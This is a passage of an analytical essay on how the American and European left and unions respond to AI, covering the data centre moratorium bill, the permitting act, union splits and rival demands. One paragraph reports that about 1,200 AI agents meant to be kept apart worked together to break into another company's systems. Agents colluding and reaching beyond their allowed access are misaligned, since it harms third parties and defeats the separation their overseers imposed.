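Five months later Sanders did propose a halt. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill on 25 March 2026 to stop the construction of AI data centres. In Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), Sanders said that Congress was "way behind" in understanding the technology. The text of Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would also stop companies from upgrading existing sites. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that did all of the following:

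- required the government to approve AI products before their release
- prevented AI from displacing workers, and shared AI companies' wealth with the public
- kept new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment
- let local communities reject them
- ensured that they created union jobs and received no subsidies

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, so that companies could not simply build elsewhere.

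The bill would let existing data centres keep running, and employers could go on replacing people with the models they already had. A moratorium would work mainly by making computing power scarcer, which raises M, the machine's yearly cost in the decision rule. That might save a job where the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker, but it would do little for a clerk whose work AI can do for a tenth of the wage.

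On the day the bill was announced, Daly reported in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* that it was unlikely to advance in either chamber. In June the House version had nine cosponsors, in a chamber of 435 members, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for another bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

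Campaigners had more success in the states and in local disputes. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported that New York had become the first state to impose a moratorium, after its Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, allied with a progressive state senator. According to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025.

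Congress then moved in the opposite direction by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up permits for power lines, pipelines and power plants, and restricts the lawsuits that can delay them. It is not mainly about AI, but a shortage of power is the biggest obstacle to opening new data centres. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, with support from 15 Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer (Edwards 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, counted 46 House Democrats in favour and most of the others against. President Trump had promised to sign it.

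Some of the Democrats who backed the act took the left's complaints seriously. Senator Martin Heinrich, who helped write it, said it would make data centres pay for the electricity and grid upgrades they need. His office cited an estimate that they would contribute about $35 billion more to transmission costs over ten years than under existing policy. Wind and solar farms also need new power lines. But the *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA)* (2026), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the act a "backdoor bailout" for AI companies with only token protection for people who pay electricity bills.

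### Unions on both sides

In April 2026 the leaders of several large unions joined Sanders in Washington to denounce "AI oligarchs". Liz Shuler, who leads the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted a 32-hour week. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* reported that Sanders was assembling union leaders to press Congress for the data centre moratorium.

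Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke alongside Sanders in April, but said that summer that her union did not support a national moratorium. The union had also set up an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI, and the companies were putting about $23 million into the academy. According to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the AFL-CIO's leaders have been reluctant to side with the public against data centres because their member unions disagree.

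The permitting act made the disagreement public. The building trades strongly supported it. The West Coast dockers' union, the flight attendants, the country's largest nurses' union and the National Education Association opposed it, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on a climate campaigning site. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) reports that some leaders who had embraced AI also faced opposition from their own members.

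### Britain, Germany and Sweden

British unions have asked for rights over AI but have not tried to stop it. In April 2024 the TUC published a draft law that would require employers to consult workers before using AI to make important decisions about them, and would give workers the right to have a person review those decisions. In 2025 it asked the government to attach conditions to public money for AI research so that the research would not be used to replace workers. California's farm workers had wanted something similar in the 1970s.

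Britain's Labour Party, which unions founded and still help to fund, won power in July 2024. Six months later Keir Starmer's government adopted a plan to build data centres faster and spread AI through public services. It also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Labour's Employment Rights Act of 2025 made it easier for unions to organise, but left out the TUC's main proposals on AI.

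German workers have stronger legal rights to influence technology. Employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration board, to introduce technology that monitors staff. In 2021 a coalition that included the Social Democrats passed a law that lets a council call in an expert at the employer's expense when it has to assess AI. A council can bargain over compensation for mass redundancies, but it has no comparable veto over technology that replaces people. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a council block staff from using ChatGPT voluntarily through their own accounts.

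Sweden's labour movement has been more relaxed about machines. In 2017 Ylva Johansson, then the Social Democratic employment minister, told The New York Times that Swedish union leaders feared old technology, not new. "We won't protect jobs. But we will protect workers", she said. Sweden pays people who lose their jobs and helps them to retrain, so a union there risks less by accepting a machine. This arrangement depends on other jobs to retrain for, which would disappear if machines replaced workers across the economy.

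### Kagan-Kans, Merchant and Bracy

In *The left is missing out on AI*, an early 2026 essay in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, Dan Kagan-Kans argued that the left had refused to think seriously about AI. He quoted The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1, which had all described chatbots as machines that only predict or rearrange words. Kagan-Kans compared this to conservatives dismissing climate change because carbon dioxide is only 0.04% of the atmosphere. In both cases, he wrote, people mistake a simple description of how something works for proof that its effects must be small. A Jacobin contributor had complained earlier, in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI*, that the left was giving up its chance to shape the technology.

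The technology writer Brian Merchant replied in his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* (2026). He cites polls in which Americans are more worried than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, and public support for the Hollywood strikes. He credits left-wing and liberal critics with much of this, though he admits that AI executives helped by announcing that they would automate everyone's job. He also suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate.

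Catherine Bracy runs TechEquity, which leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she sides mostly with Kagan-Kans, but thinks that arguing over whether AI is truly intelligent is a distraction. She thinks the public dislikes AI largely because the industry behaves badly, and that the left has not turned this dislike into a political movement. In her view, the left talks about "algorithmic bias" and corporate power while people worry about their children, their relationships and whether anyone will need them. She found Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, more persuasive on regulating AI than anyone on her own side.

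All three could be largely right, because Kagan-Kans is writing about intellectuals, Merchant about public opinion and Bracy about organisation. Kagan-Kans also makes an exception for Sanders and several other politicians. The evidence for Merchant's view has grown stronger since he wrote. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points since the spring. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported in June that 49% supported a moratorium and 16% opposed one.

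But much of the right agrees, so the left cannot claim all the credit. *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (RealClearPolling, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll in which voters in both parties preferred halting construction to expanding it, Democrats by the larger margin. Texas, which Republicans govern, has paused permits for large data centres, as New York has. The Republican senator Josh Hawley has attacked AI as a threat to working people, and voted against the permitting act that Schumer supported.

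In September Sanders, Shuler and Weingarten spoke at the same Washington event as Bannon and Amy Kremer, whose earlier group had organised the rally before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, convened the event and launched a coalition of more than 50 organisations. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) denounced Sanders and the union leaders for legitimising fascists. Whether or not that description is fair, unions need Republican votes to restrict AI, but many of the Republicans who distrust AI companies also oppose unions.

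### Whether the left believes in AI

Some left-wing writers underestimated AI, and office workers who relied on their predictions would have been misled. In the autumn of 2025, *N+1* predicted that AI's improvement "will stall". A year later, AI systems could finish programming work that takes a skilled person a day or more, and had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

The linguist Emily Bender, who helped popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", argues instead that a system trained only on text "cannot in principle" learn what words mean. This is a claim about meaning, so better performance does not refute it. But it offers little comfort to an accountant, because an employer needs correct accounts and will not keep paying a person just because the machine does not understand the accounts in Bender's sense.

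Kagan-Kans also sees a contradiction in the left's view that bosses are replacing workers with something that does not work. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow, for example, says that employers are firing productive people and installing "janky AI". But employers could do this. McCormick's moulding machines seem to have worked badly, and he still bought them to weaken a union. The podcaster Kelly Hayes made a similar point in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted*, when she told Merchant that AI "doesn't have to work particularly well to remake the world". Merchant does not think AI is useless, and told the Carnegie Endowment that there was little dispute that it could write code.

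Disbelief in AI therefore explains why some writers took little interest, but it explains little of what unions did. The union leaders who joined Sanders in April expected AI to replace people. The construction unions that support data centres don't need to deny that AI works, and they get more building work if it does.

### Warnings as advertising

Many on the left think executives exaggerate AI's dangers to make their products sound powerful. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, called criticism that repeats such exaggerations "criti-hype". In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips reports that the British socialist Richard Seymour dismissed the risk as "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. Some suspicion was reasonable, because technology investors had already made big promises about cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's virtual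 world, the metaverse.

Warnings about jobs can serve as advertising. According to In These Times' *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, Anthropic's prospectus implied a wage-based market of $40 trillion a year, larger than the one reported in August.

Phillips cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Because he gave up his job, his warning is better evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech, although he could still be wrong. He resigned after the disclosure that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be kept apart, had worked together to break into another company's systems. Phillips argues that even if companies have raised false alarms before, the left should look at evidence like this instead of dismissing it because of who benefits.

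People who distrust AI executives can still act. Sanders's moratorium bill quotes warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei to justify restricting their companies. Conor Lynch, who wrote the In These Times article, thinks a financial crash is far more likely than the boom investors expect, but argues that workers will suffer either way. A union that accepted this would prepare for layoffs in both cases, though it might hesitate to exchange jobs for shares in companies that could collapse.

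### Construction workers and office workers

Construction unions' stake in building data centres is the best-documented reason for division. Without data centres, spending on private non-residential construction in June 2026 would have been almost 8% lower than a year earlier. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. Mills Rodrigo reports that data-centre work in Northern Virginia let one branch of the electricians' union take on hundreds of apprentices. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, formed a partnership with OpenAI in March and in April agreed terms for building one of the company's Michigan campuses.

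The moratorium bill would have required these workers to give up paid work now for the promise of union jobs later, with no date for construction to restart. It was meant to protect mostly other people's jobs. Don Slaiman of the Virginia electricians defended data centres in The New York Times in August. Tyler Turner, the president of an office workers' union, replied in The Guardian that labour should unite against them because of what they make possible. Both men were sensibly representing their members. The AFL-CIO includes both kinds of worker, and would risk losing the support of some of its most powerful unions if it took either side.

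Low union membership also makes it harder to organise against AI. Sanders's staff report that the share of American workers in unions fell from over 34% in 1945 to 9% in 2024. About 10% of construction workers belong to a union, compared with fewer than 2% of workers in finance and professional services. Construction workers, who gain from the building of data centres, therefore have far more say in the labour movement than the office workers whose work AI can most easily do.

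But higher union membership would not necessarily produce more opposition. About two thirds of Swedish employees belong to a union, and Swedish union leaders have been more willing than American ones to accept new machines. Membership affects what workers can win from an employer, but their demands also depend on what happens to them if they lose their jobs.

### Leftists who want automation

The socialist tradition of welcoming machines survives mainly in what unions and politicians demand. Sanders and Fain want a 32-hour week, so that higher productivity gives workers more free time, and Sanders also wants workers to own part of their companies. Walter Reuther would have recognised the idea of worker ownership, though he opposed shortening the week at Ford.

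The left's old enthusiasm for machines is less evident in its attitudes to AI. The British journalist Aaron Bastani argued in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) that machines could free people from most work. When a blogger used the book to urge leftists to embrace AI, Aftermath replied that Bastani himself did not seem to support generative AI. Most writers on the American left are hostile to AI, so an old enthusiasm for machines cannot explain why the American left has not organised more against it.

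Others on the left have practical objections to opposing AI. Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project, worries that the left will refuse to use AI in campaigns and policy work while the right takes advantage of it. In one survey, 44% of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who ran for Congress on regulating AI, wants to use AI companies' money to modernise the electricity grid. Neither position requires accepting mass job losses, and a union could, for example, use AI to plan a campaign against an employer who wants to replace its members.

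### Electricity bills before jobs

The left's campaigns against AI have often concentrated on harms other than job losses. The dockers' union had spent more than sixty years bargaining over machines, but its letter opposing the permitting act did not mention automation. The union objected to weaker environmental reviews, data centres on public land, and threats to water supplies and energy costs. Ocasio-Cortez's statement announcing the moratorium listed surveillance by immigration authorities, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, but not jobs, which Sanders addressed.

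Campaigners have a practical reason to focus on data centres more than on job losses. A data centre needs land, power and permits, and residents can ask officials at a public meeting to refuse them. They have no comparable way to stop an insurance company from leaving clerical posts empty. Germany's works councils have a similar reason to focus on surveillance, because the law gives them more control over monitoring than over job losses. Artists can sue over copyright, but workers usually cannot sue an employer for buying software that does their job.

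It is hard to tell how much of the anger at data centres is about AI. In Axios's June poll, only 8% of people who opposed data centres knew of one near their home, so wider concerns must have motivated many of them. But the Annenberg survey found that views of AI in general stayed stable while opposition to local data centres rose sharply. According to *Speaking to capital*, an essay on AI and left-wing politics, most opponents in a Gallup poll were worried about the environment. Many of them might accept a data centre that ran on clean power and paid its own bills, even though it would threaten just as many jobs.

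Blocking one data centre also protects few jobs if the company can build it in another county. The Luddites faced the same difficulty when they broke frames in Nottinghamshire. The campaign would have to stop enough construction to make computing power noticeably more expensive, and hospitals and researchers would pay the higher price as well as employers who wanted to cut staff.

### Parties and money

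Union members in Britain and the United States mostly depend on centre-left parties that also want investment from AI companies. Britain's Labour government is the clearest case, since it could have adopted the TUC's draft law but chose other priorities. Merchant counted California's No Robo Bosses Act, a bill to restrict automated management, among the left's achievements. The legislature passed it, but Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, vetoed it in October 2025.

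Companies can also make it risky for candidates to oppose AI. Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) includes a complaint that candidates were avoiding the subject for fear of attack advertisements paid for by a few AI billionaires and companies. This motive is hard to verify because candidates who keep quiet seldom explain why. Some Democrats took the risk. OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) describes how Francesca Hong built support for her campaign for governor of Wisconsin by calling for a moratorium.

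Democrats had other reasons to support the permitting act, including clean energy and construction jobs, so their votes do not prove that AI companies bought their support. But public opinion alone was not enough to stop about a third of the party's senators from voting for it, only weeks after midterm voters had backed measures against data centres.

### What to ask for

The left has no agreed demand comparable to the eight-hour day. Sanders alone has made five proposals: a shorter working week, a robot tax, a moratorium, a ban on superintelligence and a public fund that would own part of the AI industry. The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026) attacked the fund as a bailout for the companies. The Teamsters want a human safety driver in every robotaxi. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*,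 part of a series produced with the AFL-CIO's technology institute, calls for laws to give unions more power to bargain with employers.

Some of these demands conflict. A public fund that owned AI shares would earn more if employers replaced more people, while a moratorium would probably lower its income. A 32-hour week with no loss of pay raises the cost of an hour's work by 25%. In the example used for the decision rule, an employer who still needed the same number of hours would pay 5.0 million a year instead of 4.0 million. Leaving strikes aside, a machine at 4.3 million would then be cheaper than the workers. A robot tax of more than 0.7 million a year would make the workers cheaper again, so the shorter week would protect more jobs if the tax came with it.

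Campaigners against data centres have a simpler demand, that none be built in their area. Homeowners, environmentalists, nurses and Republicans can all support it without agreeing on wages or the future of work. Nobody has yet found a demand on behalf of office workers that is as easy to explain and that an employer or council could grant quickly.
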